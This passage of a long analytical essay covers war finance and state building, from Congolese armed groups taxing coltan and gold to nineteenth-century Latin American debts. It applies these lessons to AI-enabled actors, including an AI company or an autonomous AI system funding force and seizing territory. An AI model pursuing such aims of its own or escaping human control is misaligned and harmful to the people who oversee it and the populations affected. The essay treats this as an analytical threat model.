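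Armies do not automatically copy each other's use of ground robots. Bidochko found at least 32 Russian models, with confirmed combat use for about 20, but nothing like Ukraine's volume of missions. Russia can afford to lose more soldiers, so it has less need of robots. Ukraine also targets Russia's robots. It says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, although Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's own count since 2022 is only 3,213. Ukraine says these losses have pushed Russia into using troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. An army that had replaced its soldiers with robots could not fall back on troops in this way.

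## Whether AI can make people and goods easier to tax

Robots and drones could lower the cost of taking and holding a district, but a ruler also needs revenue from it. With Lane's figures, where revenue is 75 and holding costs 50, a fifth more revenue would raise the surplus from 25 to 40 and cut the doubling time from 3.1 years to 2.1. AI could plausibly raise revenue by helping a ruler learn who lives in a place and what they own or earn, which the ruler has to know before working out what they owe. Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* that "what can't be seen can't be taxed". But in most recent trials, AI has helped much more with finding tax than with collecting it.

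### Grain, tubers and surnames

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The origin of the state* that the rise of the first states depended more on whether an outsider could take the crop than on whether farmers produced more food than they needed. The conventional explanation emphasizes this surplus, which supported an elite that lived on taxes. Wheat, barley and rice are easy to take because they ripen at a known time and in plain view, and farmers have to store them for the rest of the year. A tax collector can arrive after the harvest and carry off part of the store. Cassava can stay in the ground for many months and rots within days of being dug up, so there is rarely a store to take.

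A later replication study, also called *The Origin of the State*, breaks the argument into three claims: growing cereals led to more hierarchy, more productive land did not, and societies that lived on roots or tubers had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm. Because societies choose their crops, and a strong state might push its subjects towards grain, Mayshar and colleagues looked at how much better each region's land suited cereals than roots, a difference that rulers did not choose. Their measure of hierarchy mostly counts levels of authority above the village, so it is only indirect evidence of how much tax anyone collected.

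Later rulers also made their subjects easier to identify and count, a quality the American political scientist James Scott called legibility. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments imposed permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, so that an official who had never visited a village could tell who lived there and what they owed. Scott warned that such records leave out most of what local people know, and that rulers who trust them too much make bad decisions. AI could produce the records far more cheaply, for example by tracing houses on satellite photographs or reading old paper files, but they would still leave out much of that local knowledge.

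### Two price booms in eastern Congo

The best modern evidence on how the visibility of goods affects armed rulers comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government has lost control of large areas since the 1990s. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) studied when armed groups there became "stationary bandits", the economist Mancur Olson's term for armed rulers who stay in one place and tax it regularly instead of looting it.

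Nobody had kept statistics on this, so his surveyors compiled a yearly history, starting in 1995, of 411 mines and the 239 villages where the miners' families lived. They spent a week in each village, interviewed six to eight households in private, and trained local people to compile a separate history. Then they compared the two versions at a day-long meeting. The histories depend on memories, some of them nearly twenty years old, so some of the dates are probably wrong.

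Two mineral price booms gave Sánchez de la Sierra something close to an experiment, because armed groups in Congo had very little influence on either price. At the start of 2000, Sony announced its PlayStation 2 console, which used a metal from coltan, a bulky ore that miners in eastern Congo dig by hand. Processing firms rushed to buy, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more gradually, especially after 2006, and by 2012 it was up to six times as high as before.

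Armed groups could tax coltan much more easily than gold. Carriers took coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, along paths that a few gunmen could block. A gold miner typically found 0.1 to 10 grams in a day and could hide it by swallowing it. At average world prices over the period, a kilogram of gold was worth about 128 times as much as a kilogram of coltan.

To separate the effect of prices from everything else that happens in a war, Sánchez de la Sierra compared places with and without each mineral as its price changed:

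$$Y_{jt} = \alpha_j + \beta_t + \gamma_c C_j p_{ct} + \gamma_g G_j p_{gt} + \varepsilon_{jt}$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ records whether something happened in place $j$ in year $t$, such as an armed group taxing the mine. $C_j$ and $G_j$ equal one if the place has coltan or gold, and $p_{ct}$ and $p_{gt}$ are the logarithms of the two prices. $\alpha_j$ absorbs permanent differences between places, such as distance from the border. $\beta_t$ absorbs events that affected the whole region in a given year, such as a peace agreement, and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is what remains unexplained. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how much more a place with the mineral changed than places without it. He used American prices because armed groups could have affected local ones.

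His 2018 manuscript gives the estimates per unit of the logarithm. The table converts them into the percentage-point effect of a doubling in price.

| What armed groups did | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the area | +14 | No clear effect |
| Ruled the mine | +5 | No clear effect |
| Taxed output leaving the mine | +4 | No clear effect |
| Charged miners a fee to work | No clear effect | +3 (weak evidence) |
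| Ruled the miners' village | No clear effect | +8 |
| Protected the village | No clear effect | +10 |
| Taxed the village market | −2 | +5 |
| Ran a tax administration in the village | −3 | +5 |

By these estimates, a lasting rise in the price of coltan from $90 to $590 would make an armed group about 13 percentage points more likely to rule a coltan mine. The groups blocked the paths out of the mines and took a share of each load. The effect came mainly from mines near airstrips, which traders used to fly the ore out.

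Gold is easy to hide, so roadblocks were little use for taxing it. Armed groups instead taxed people and markets in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, on average about ten hours' walk from the mine. They also sold permits to work in the mines, because miners are harder to hide. Taxing a whole village takes staff, lists of residents and some way of settling disputes, so the groups built administrations. In coltan villages, by contrast, they dismantled their existing tax offices, apparently because roadblocks raised more money.

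This fits Tilly's rule that costlier activities leave more organisation behind. Sánchez de la Sierra compares the coltan areas to England, which could rely on customs duties, and the gold areas to France, which had to tax small transactions in the interior.

Armed groups took over more coltan mines within a year of the price rise. After the price fell, the coltan mines took three to six years to resemble other mines again. A simple tax can therefore appear much faster than the taxes Tilly's kings built, provided there is something valuable and bulky to tax.

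The evidence for coltan is stronger than for gold because the coltan price jumped suddenly for a reason unrelated to Congo. The gold price rose while the Congolese army was also moving into gold areas, and soldiers running their own protection rackets account for much of the increase in armed rule there. But the growth in tax administrations remains when Sánchez de la Sierra compares each organisation only with itself, and it gets stronger when he leaves out the army.

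Villagers were sometimes better off under an armed ruler than under none. An index of household welfare, combining savings, weddings and immigration, was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a militia ruled a village than when nobody did, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under an army unit. Armed groups from outside the area, which had weaker ties to the people they taxed, brought no such gain.

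### How the NDC-R taxed 38,480 adults

The Nduma Defence of Congo–Rénové, or NDC-R, ran one of the most developed of these tax systems. It split from an older militia in 2014, and within about five years it controlled more land than any other Congolese armed group. By Sánchez de la Sierra's figures, its 2,377 fighters and administrators controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults in September 2017, or about one member for every 16 taxpayers.

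Congo Research Group's *For the Army, With the Army, Like the Army?* (2022) describes how Guidon Shimiray's armed group collected its main tax. Each month, everyone aged 15 to 59 had to buy a token, a dated and stamped receipt that cost 1,000 Congolese francs, or about 60 cents. Shimiray oversaw their production, and local commanders gave the tokens to village chiefs to distribute. Fighters checked for tokens at random and at roadblocks. Anyone without one risked detention, a beating, or a fine of at least ten times the price.

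At that price, 38,480 tokens would bring in about $23,000 a month, or less than $10 for each member. Ordinary fighters earned between $6 and $25 a month and senior officers about $75, so the token tax could cover little more than the lowest wages. The NDC-R also charged miners $4.30 a month and vehicles $19, took a tenth of businesses' turnover, and collected food from every family each week. Its commanders ran monopolies on cigarettes and alcohol around the mines. Together, these sources of income let the group pay its fighters fairly regularly, which few armed groups in the region did.

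### What software could do for a rebel tax office

Much of the NDC-R's paperwork is work that AI does well. The group ran a census in each village and audited taxpayers. Software could keep the census up to date, match names spelled in different ways, and compare what a trader declared with what had passed through the roadblocks. At the roadblocks, cameras that recognised faces or number plates could replace the tokens, which people can lend to one another, but someone would still have to stop the lorries.

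Courts are harder to automate. The NDC-R punished theft, tax evasion, espionage and sexual offences, and sent some other cases to state courts or customary tribunals. A language model could take statements in local languages, look up earlier rulings and suggest a judgment. But people obey a court partly because they think it has the right to decide and partly because they fear its guards, and a model would provide neither that authority nor the guards.

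Even on generous assumptions, software could not replace most of the NDC-R's members. The group owned 2,028 AK-47 rifles, so if each rifle had one user, about 350 members carried another weapon or none. If all 350 were clerks and software replaced them, the group would still have 53 members per 1,000 taxpayers. The village chiefs who helped with collection would also still be needed, and they are probably not included in the membership figures.

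Software would also need data, and parts of the NDC-R's territory had no mobile phone network. People there used high-frequency radios, which the group also taxed.

Better records might also increase resistance, because armed men with a more complete list of taxpayers would go to more homes to collect. In July 2019, a fighter killed a teacher in the town of Muhanga for refusing to pay, and residents burned the fighter alive.

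### Finding what people owe

Governments with far better records than the NDC-R already use AI to look for unpaid tax. The share of tax administrations using it rose from 26 per cent in 2018 to 48 per cent in 2023, according to OECD figures that Mittra and colleagues cite.

AI is most useful for taxing income when someone other than the taxpayer also reports it. In Denmark, evasion was close to zero on income that employers reported and about 45 per cent among the self-employed. When an employer also deducts the tax, the government gets the money before the worker does. Software can compare millions of such reports, but a tax authority that doesn't compare them gains little from having them. In Uganda, buyers and sellers reported different amounts for their dealings with each other 79 per cent of the time, and the tax authority did not notice.

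Electronic devices that send a record of each sale to the tax office have had mixed results. Value-added tax (VAT) revenue rose by about 5 per cent in Rwanda and 48 per cent in Ethiopia, but did not rise in Kenya or Zambia. In Peru, electronic invoicing increased firms' reported sales by more than 5 per cent in the first year and 10 to 15 per cent by the fourth. These are ordinary digital tools, but AI systems would analyse the data they produce.

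For a ruler without such data, property is easier to tax because nobody can move a house. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that officials assessing property tax in Senegal fell short because they knew too little, not because they colluded with owners. Owners who faced the same bill did not care whether an algorithm had set it. This is encouraging for a ruler who wants to automate assessment, at least if people already accept that ruler as a government.

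*Using Machine Learning to Create a Property Tax Roll* (Bergeron, Fournier and colleagues, 2023) showed that simple machine learning could estimate property values across Kananga, a large city in central Congo, from a small number of in-person appraisals. Algorithms that worked from photographs did much worse, and the best of them came within 20 per cent of the target value for only 9 per cent of properties. Image models have improved a great deal since, and J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field trials, reports that a team in Pakistan is testing another image model.

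In a trial in Senegal, tax inspectors picked half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring formula picked the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) reports that the formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and uncovered 47 per cent less evasion. Another version of the paper puts these figures at 18 points and 89 per cent. A modern AI system would probably score risk better, but that might not have changed the result much, because the inspectors who chose the rival cases also decided how hard to work on each audit.

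### Getting them to pay

Economists often divide the risk that a tax evader faces into three parts:

$$P(\text{punished}) = P(\text{audited}) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{audited}) \times P(\text{punished} \mid \text{caught})$$

Suppose an authority audits 5 per cent of evaders, catches half of those, and punishes 40 per cent of the ones it catches. An evader then has a 1 per cent chance of punishment. If AI let the authority audit four times as many evaders and catch all those it audited, the chance would rise to 8 per cent. But if the courts and inspectors could handle no more cases than before, the chance would stay at 1 per cent however many evaders AI found.

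Shell companies in Delhi issue fake invoices so that other firms can claim tax credits they are not owed, which costs the government about $300 million a year. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning model that searched the records of who sold to whom. The model identified bogus firms accurately, and Mittra and colleagues estimated that the government could have recovered $15 million to $40 million a year in tax. But inspections based on the model did not significantly increase the amount recovered or the number of bogus firms struck off. Barwahwala and colleagues attribute this to selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's procedures.

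Ecuador had more success by pursuing the shell companies' clients, which were easier to trace. After the authorities warned clients of a possible audit, the additional tax firms filed rose by 81 per cent. A list of evaders is more useful when the authorities can find the people on it and those people have something to lose.

*Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Kananga that randomly assigned neighbourhoods to property tax collection by city chiefs or by state agents. Compared with state agents, chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44 per cent, although they also took more bribes. Their main advantage was knowing which of their neighbours were likely to pay.

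Software can help officials acquire some of this knowledge. In Ghana, a device that guided revenue collectors to the right properties increased the number of bills they delivered by about a quarter but doubled the revenue they collected. The collectors spent less time searching for addresses, so they were able to learn which households tended to pay and concentrate on those. This is one of the most promising results for technology in tax collection, and it depended on collectors going from house to house.

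Weak enforcement also limits how much tax a ruler can charge. *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly varied the tax rates of 38,028 property owners in Congo. Cutting the standard rate by about a third would maximise revenue, it found, because enough extra people would pay to make up for the lower bills. An AI system that calculated every bill correctly at the old rate would have collected less than a cruder system using the lower rate.

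More accurate property values make other kinds of tax possible. J-PAL describes the Congolese tax roll built with machine learning as a way to test progressive taxation, which charges owners of expensive property a higher rate. *Does Progressivity Raise Tax Capacity?* (Tourek, Laroche and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the trial that followed in Kananga, progressive rates raised 56 per cent more revenue than a single rate. But the richest owners paid a smaller share of their property's value than poorer ones until later years, when the authority targeted enforcement at high-value properties.

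It is still unclear how many of these visits a government needs. *Improving Tax Administration in Weak States* (Danner, 2025) sets out a trial on 48,450 properties in Kananga. Every owner receives a bill, but collectors follow up in only half of the neighbourhoods, and some owners get instructions for paying by phone. If phone payments and text messages bring in nearly as much as collectors do, a ruler could tax a city with far fewer staff. Danner notes that almost every society has used in-person collection, but nobody had good evidence on whether it was worth the cost.

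### Cash, concealment and flight

People who expect a ruler to tax whatever he can see have a reason to hide their goods or leave. Phone payments pass through a company that can report them or deduct tax, much as ships bound for the Baltic had to pass Denmark. A ruler who controlled that company could tax trade with very few officials. But Innovations for Poverty Action's *Why Cash Persists* finds that many Tanzanians still buy everyday goods with cash, even though more than 60 per cent of adults there have mobile wallets. Taxing phone payments gives people another reason to use cash. According to BusinessDay's *Why taxing mobile money in Africa costs more than it yields*, the IMF, the World Bank and a UN commission have all concluded that such taxes cost more than they bring in.

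Businesses also found ways round electronic sales devices in most countries that introduced them. Some had good reason, since research that Mittra and colleagues cite found small firms spending more to comply with detailed reporting rules than they paid in VAT. AI could reduce this burden by filling in the forms, and so bring in some firms that stay unregistered because registering is too much trouble, but it would do less to attract those avoiding the tax itself.

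A rebel ruler's enemy may also control the banks. The M23, a Rwandan-backed group, captured the two largest cities in eastern Congo in early 2025 and says 11 million people live in its territory. The government in Kinshasa closed the banks there, which caused cash shortages and shrank the economy the rebels wanted to tax. The New Humanitarian reported in May 2026 that the M23's tax agency was asking aid organisations to pay income tax on their staff's salaries and to list their payments to suppliers. Danish tax officials rely on this kind of outside report, but the rebels had to send agents to offices to demand payment, and many organisations resisted. The M23 did get aid groups to accept visa fees of $50 to $500 for visiting foreigners, who are easy to see at a border and can be turned away, much like miners at the entrance to a gold mine.

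Drones can count lorries and fields, so better surveillance would probably shift wealth into forms that are harder to watch, such as gold carried in a pocket. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that many people in the hills of Southeast Asia had gone there to escape lowland states, and grew root crops partly because tax collectors could not easily take them. Historians dispute how many moved for that reason. Satellites would make such people easier to find, but a ruler would still have to send someone into the hills to collect, and the trip might cost more than the tax.

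A ruler with too few taxpayers can seek loans or mineral income instead, or turn to plunder. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues) reports that Congolese rebels began plundering when a military operation stopped them from taxing.

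## Paying for force with outside money: the lesson of Latin America

A ruler who cannot collect much tax can still pay soldiers with money from other sources. Most Latin American governments did this in the nineteenth century, using duties on foreign trade, loans from London and printed banknotes. They fought often, yet few built the tax offices that bellicist theory predicts. Scholars still disagree about why, and their debate is relevant to AI-enabled actors, some of which could have far more outside money than any Latin American president did.

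### Wars that left debts

In *Blood and Debt*, Centeno (1997) examined the finances of 11 Latin American countries. Their governments spent money much as European war-makers had. Mexico spent 96 per cent of its 1822 budget on its armed forces and debts, and Brazil spent 87 per cent in 1867.

Very little of this money came from taxing wealth or output. Customs duties supplied about a third of revenue in Britain, but at least two-thirds in Brazil and Chile and often more than nine-tenths in Argentina. A few soldiers in the main ports could collect these duties. Taxes on wealth and production brought Brazil less than 4 per cent of its ordinary revenue, even in war years. In Argentina in the 1830s, the tax on a ranch with 19,000 head of cattle was 540 depreciated pesos. Neither Brazil nor Chile raised half as much revenue per person as Britain.

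Governments covered the rest by borrowing and printing money. During the Paraguayan War of 1864–1870, in which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay fought Paraguay, Brazil increased the currency in circulation from 29 million to 151 million milreis. It also borrowed £5 million abroad in 1865. European kings had printed money and borrowed too, but many of them later had to tax their subjects to repay the debt. Centeno writes that in Latin America "the fiscal reckoning never came".

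Centeno concludes that war builds a state only under three conditions:

- The ruler has no easier source of money than the population.
- The government already has enough officials to manage a sudden rise in revenue and spending.
- The central government already controls its territory, and a powerful social group is willing to support it.

Most of Latin America met none of these conditions. The wars of independence had wrecked economies and left weapons in the hands of provincial strongmen. Brazil abandoned a census in the early 1850s because people suspected it would lead to new taxes or conscription. Argentina faced 85 rebellions while fighting Paraguay. Landowners generally expected to keep their estates whichever government won, so they saw little reason to pay for defence. As Chilean troops advanced on Lima in 1880, Peru's government asked the public to lend it 10 million soles and received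 1 million, mostly from poorer people.

Centeno's 2002 book, also called *Blood and Debt*, put more weight on the kind of war. According to Stuenkel's (2016) review, the book contrasts total wars, which let a state centralise and change its relationship with its citizens, with Latin America's limited wars, which mostly left debts.

### Loans as a way to avoid taxing

Queralt's *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* argues from wars around the world since 1816 that foreign credit had a similar effect beyond Latin America. A government that pays for a war with taxes has to find out what people own and check that they pay. Taxpayers often get some say over spending in return, which gives them a reason to keep paying after the war.

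A war financed by a foreign loan can still strengthen the state if the government later taxes people to repay the loan. But many borrowers stopped paying, and their creditors wrote off the debt or accepted something other than tax money. Lenders often took customs houses, railways or state monopolies as security. A government that lost its customs house had less revenue than before and soon needed another loan. Queralt concludes that the growth of international lending in the nineteenth century weakened the connection between war and state building.

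Other scholars give war a smaller part. In Schenoni's summary of their work, Marcus Kurtz emphasises free labour and elites' willingness to hand authority to a central government. Hillel Soifer points to countries with a single dominant city, whose leaders could send their own officials into the provinces. Sebastián Mazzuca argues that Latin American leaders built states to serve trade, while European leaders had built them to fight. All three explanations, like Centeno's third condition, depend on who supported the central government at home.

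### The case for war

Schenoni's 2024 book, *Bringing War Back In*, replies that scholars have projected Latin America's peaceful twentieth century back onto a violent nineteenth. An earlier article by Schenoni counts 8 international wars in Latin America and 11 in Europe between 1820 and 1914. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average and killed 1.23 per cent of the population, against 6 months and 0.29 per cent in Europe. In 1850, Latin America had only 47 pairs of neighbours that could fight each other, while Europe had 259. Schenoni's later summary on the blog Broadstreet gives Latin America almost twice as many wars as Europe, which doesn't match these figures, but the wars were clearly long and deadly.

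Schenoni (2025), in *Beyond Colonialism*, also doubts that outside money was available when governments needed it. He notes that half of the states at war were in default on their debts or under naval blockade. He tested the point more broadly by looking at militarised disputes, in which one state threatened or used force against another. These disputes did not raise customs revenue, tariffs or the chance of getting a foreign loan, and sometimes lowered them. Currencies lost about 20 per cent of their value on average. Coups and civil wars were two to three times as likely during international wars.

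Schenoni interprets the falling currencies as a hidden tax on everyone who held money, and the coups and revolts as a response to it. Governments then needed more force at home to put the revolts down. On this reading, war did start the extraction–coercion cycle in Latin America.

The results are good evidence that a government could not simply raise more money abroad whenever a crisis began, but weaker evidence about who paid for the wars. A government that already relied on customs duties could spend them on soldiers without raising the rates, and an average over many disputes can hide a large loan such as Brazil's in 1865. Centeno and Schenoni agree that printed money mattered a great deal. But a government with a printing press and a ban on rival currencies can tax people through inflation without learning who owns what, so it gains little that would help it collect other taxes later.

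### Comparing winners and losers

Schenoni argues that wartime institutions last if the country wins and decay if it loses. In Latin America, politicians in the capital wanted higher taxes and a larger army, and provincial strongmen resisted. Those strongmen risked looking like traitors if the country won, but after a defeat provincial elites took over and dismantled what was left of the wartime institutions.

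To measure the effect, Schenoni compared countries before and after a defeat, using 18 countries from 1865 to 1913:

$$Y_{ct} = \alpha_c + \delta_t + \lambda D_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $Y_{ct}$ is the length of country $c$'s railways in year $t$, or the logarithm of its government revenue per head. $D_{ct}$ equals one in every year after the country loses a war. The terms $\alpha_c$ and $\delta_t$ serve the same purpose as in the study of Congolese mines, but for countries and years, and $\lambda$ is the estimated effect of defeat.

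He chose railways because a government needed some control over land before anyone could lay track across it, and because telegraph lines, post offices and police stations usually followed the track.

| What the comparison allows for | Railways in defeated countries | Revenue per head in defeated countries |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent differences and common yearly events | 1,719 miles shorter | 41% lower |
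| The same, plus exports, army size, schooling and other factors | 391 miles shorter | 17% lower |
| Those other factors and the previous year's level | 12 miles shorter after one year, about 370 after twenty | 2% lower after one year, about 15% after twenty |

The article puts the first two revenue losses at 70 and 20 per cent, but its estimates of $\lambda$, −0.533 and −0.185, correspond to losses of 41 and 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is how much more an undefeated country would collect than a defeated one.

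Schenoni treats the last row's one-year figures as a lower bound. They look tiny, but each year's shortfall carries over into the next. If a share $\rho$ carries over, the shortfall after $n$ years is

$$d_n = \lambda\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}$$

The estimated $\rho$ is 1.04 for railways and 0.874 for revenue, which gives the twenty-year figures in the table. These figures are close to those in the second row, so two quite different methods roughly agree. A loss of 391 miles of railway is about a fifth of the 2,025 miles the average country had in 1900.

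The estimate in the first row is probably too high. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were all on the winning side, and they are so large that their railway booms make any group without them look poor by comparison. The estimate in the second row could be too low, because it controls for army size and government spending, both of which defeat would reduce.

All these estimates rest on few countries. The data start in 1865, after Ecuador lost its war in 1863, so only Paraguay, Peru, Bolivia, Guatemala and Honduras go from undefeated to defeated during the period, and Paraguay was already at war when it began. Schenoni found no significant difference between the trends of future losers and other countries before defeat, but a difference would be hard to detect in such a small group.

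The gap kept growing for more than twenty years. Schenoni takes this as a sign that politics caused it, since wartime destruction does most of its damage at once. That inference is reasonable for some countries, but in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883) Chile also took provinces from Peru and Bolivia that were rich in nitrates, which were exported as fertiliser. By 1900 nitrates and iodine supplied half of Chile's revenue, so Peru would have fallen further behind Chile each year even if Peru's politicians had remained united.

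### Paraguay's collapse after 1870

Paraguay is the most important case because it came closest to the European pattern before it lost the war. Three successive dictators had built a state that, by mid-century, owned 90 per cent of the land and handled 80 per cent of trade. It had its own foundry, shipyard and railway. Foreign trade provided only about 40 per cent of its revenue, and it had no foreign debt when the war began. Centeno concludes that it paid for the war by mobilising the entire country, although no financial records survive.

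Paraguay started the war with around 40,000 soldiers, more than its enemies had combined. After Paraguay won at Curupaití in 1866, the allies were close to giving up. The allies captured the fortress of Humaitá in 1868, which practically decided the war. About 310,000 people died in battle on all sides, making this the deadliest war between states anywhere from 1815 to 1914.

The victors disbanded Paraguay's army and destroyed its forts and shipyards. Local families competed for the occupiers' favour, and when the last foreign troops left in 1876, assassins killed the president, a former president and a leading candidate. The army shrank from 70,000 soldiers at the height of the war to 2,500, whose pay still took a fifth of the budget. Under laws passed in 1883 and 1885, the government sold off most of its land. The two parties that emerged both wanted a minimal state.

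To estimate the effect of defeat, Schenoni built a "synthetic" Paraguay, a weighted average of other Latin American countries chosen to resemble Paraguay before the defeat. Two decades after the war, this undefeated Paraguay would have had over 250 more miles of railway than the real one and three times its revenue. The method works best when the comparison countries went through everything except the defeat, but no other country in the region lost nearly as large a share of its people, so some of the gap must come from the deaths themselves.

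Direct extraction gave Paraguay a formidable army, but the country still lost its war. Chile won its war, lived largely on nitrates afterwards, and laid 2,000 miles of railway track in six years. A ruler can therefore do well for decades on outside income, and building a tax state does not guarantee keeping it.

### Where the two accounts meet

Centeno and Schenoni agree more than their books' titles suggest. In 1997, Centeno noted that government grew in Argentina and Brazil after their victory, while Peru and Paraguay practically ceased to function as states after their defeats. In an endorsement of Schenoni's book, he calls its focus on outcomes "a great innovation". Schenoni accepts that the absence of total wars in the twentieth century left Latin America behind Europe. Both also think a war leaves lasting institutions only where a domestic coalition wants to keep them.

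Their remaining disagreement is largely about what to measure. Centeno looks for taxes on people and property, while Schenoni looks at total revenue per head and railways. Chile does well on Schenoni's measures, but Centeno still considers it to have been close to a rentier state, one that relies on outside or resource income and little on taxing its people. They also disagree on whether Chile adopted an income tax during the War of the Pacific. Schenoni writes that it did, while Centeno writes that the legislature repeatedly failed to impose one.

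Schenoni's measure is the better guide to what a government can do while its income lasts, but Centeno's is more useful for judging a new ruler with enemies because it better indicates what a government can do when that income stops.

### Customers, investors and thieves

A large AI company gets its money from customers, few of whom live anywhere it might want to govern. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), the AI developer Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wants territory, but the figure gives a sense of scale. The 20,000-strong security force costed earlier for a territory of one million people would need $100 million a year, so Anthropic's revenue for that quarter equals 170 years of that cost.

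However, revenue is a poor guide to what a company can spare. According to the securities filing that Fortune describes, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Such a company could pay for soldiers only if its investors agreed to fund them. Investors can be generous with a growing business, as bondholders were with Latin American presidents, but they would probably want data centres or chips as collateral.

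Theft brings in money without customers or investors. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). The full sum would pay for the same security force for 63 years, but thieves usually can't spend everything they steal, because exchanges freeze some of the coins and launderers take a share of the rest. By South Korean estimates, $6.3 billion is about a fifth of North Korea's annual economic output.

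None of this money came from North Korea's own people, so the government did not have to assess their incomes or bargain with them to get it. But North Korea had a huge army and a pervasive police force long before it had skilled hackers, and stolen money has not destroyed either. This fits Centeno's emphasis on timing. Outside income probably does less harm to a government that already has an administration than to one that has yet to build it, and a newly successful AI-enabled actor would still have to build one.

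Outside income is also most likely to fail in wartime. Foreign navies blockaded Argentina in 1827, 1839 and 1846, and each time the loss of customs revenue caused a fiscal crisis. An AI company that seized land could lose its customers, bank accounts and chip supplies within weeks. It would then have to start taxing the population immediately, without a tax office or experience of running one. An actor funded by theft has less to fear from sanctions but cannot budget on future thefts. An AI system acting on its own aims would have the least secure income, since people could freeze its accounts or shut off its computers.

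A state that uses AI can more easily keep paying its soldiers if one source of income stops, because it can add software revenue or stolen money to the taxes it already collects.

### How cheap war could leave little government

Tilly's cost rule, that costlier activities leave more organisation behind, implies that cheap war should leave less. What matters for state building is the part of the cost that a ruler has to raise at home. If a war costs $C$ and outside income covers $X$ of it, the amount to raise from the population is

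$$E = \max(0,\; C - X)$$

Suppose a war costs 100 and outside income is 60, so the ruler needs 40 in taxes. If AI cut the cost of the war to 70, the ruler would need only 10, so a 30 per cent fall in cost would reduce the need for taxes by 75 per cent. At a cost of 60 or less, the ruler would need no taxes and could take the land without sending assessors to its villages.

Peru's exports of guano, seabird droppings used as fertiliser, show how rulers respond when $X$ is large. In 1855 the government used the income to abolish its main tax on indigenous people. According to Centeno, it also put off modernising the rest of its tax system. Serious reform came in the 1870s, as guano income was running out. President Manuel Pardo organised elected local governments, made education compulsory, set up a college for officials and carried out Peru's first national census in 1876.

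European history is a strong counterargument. Cheap foot soldiers made war more expensive because every ruler needed more of them than the enemy had. Drones have followed the same pattern in Ukraine, where each one is cheap but the army has to keep replacing them. So $C$ might rise between well-matched opponents even as each weapon gets cheaper, and rulers would have to tax after all. The argument for thin government applies best to an attack on a weakly defended district.

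AI could also make administration cheaper, so a ruler with no pressing need for taxes might still set up registers and a tax system. But taxing people creates enemies even if the software is free. Pardo's reforms were mild by European standards, yet a provincial leader, Nicolás de Piérola, rebelled against the central government three times in the 1870s. He then took power in a coup during the War of the Pacific and undid much of what Pardo had built. A ruler who can pay for everything with outside money has little reason to risk such opposition.

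Such a ruler could look strong for years. The weakness would appear when the outside money ran short, or when the district needed something besides guards, such as a court people trusted.

### Whether AI rivalry builds states

Some scholars expect AI to strengthen states without any war. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, adapts Tilly's theory to the race for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country develops with its own infrastructure, data, workers and companies. Wang argues that when leaders believe rivals are pulling ahead, they build up the government's ability to raise resources, direct the economy, provide services and gather information, and that they do this more when they perceive sharper rivalry.

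Wang examined the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. The United States, which sees China as a direct challenger, made the greatest effort and went furthest in restricting exports of advanced chips. Brazil has no serious regional rival and did the least. France and Singapore came in between. The theory predicts this ordering.

National wealth and technical skill would also predict this for the United States and Brazil, and four countries are too few to separate the explanations. Wang chose all four because they had expanded state capacity in response to AI competition, so the sample can illustrate how rivalry might build states but cannot show how often it fails to. The evidence is mostly speeches, strategies and new institutions, which show what governments intend better than what they can do.

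The ability to raise resources is the part of Wang's argument closest to Tilly's, and it has the weakest support.

| Country | Funding that Wang counts | Wang's rating |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Up to $500 billion, through the Stargate project | Very strong |
| France | More than €10 billion from public and private sources | Strong |
| Singapore | A target of about $10 billion, tied to national AI projects | Strong |
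| Brazil | About $4 billion from public and private sources | Moderate |

Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to build AI infrastructure. Wang describes it as led by the state and carried out by companies, but concedes that direct extraction from American society remains limited. A government that can call on private investors does not need to raise taxes, so the largest figure in the table is more like a nineteenth-century foreign loan than a war tax.

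The case is stronger for other kinds of state capacity. To restrict chip exports, the United States needs officials who can license sales and trace shipments. France created an institute in 2025 to evaluate AI models, and Singapore set up a National AI Office. These offices could last, and they may help states control a technology that firms and armed groups also want. But they do not collect taxes or govern villages, and these countries had working administrations before the race began.

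Rivalry would more closely resemble Tilly's mechanism if it led governments to impose new taxes that remained after the race eased. A direct threat to property is more likely to have that effect than a contest over whose model is best. Centeno notes that English and Dutch elites accepted high taxes because they feared foreign conquest, while Latin American landowners mostly did not. An AI-enabled actor that began seizing land from its owners might frighten the wealthy in neighbouring countries into paying for stronger states, even if it never built a state itself.

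## Fixed borders, thin settlement and recognition: the lesson of Africa

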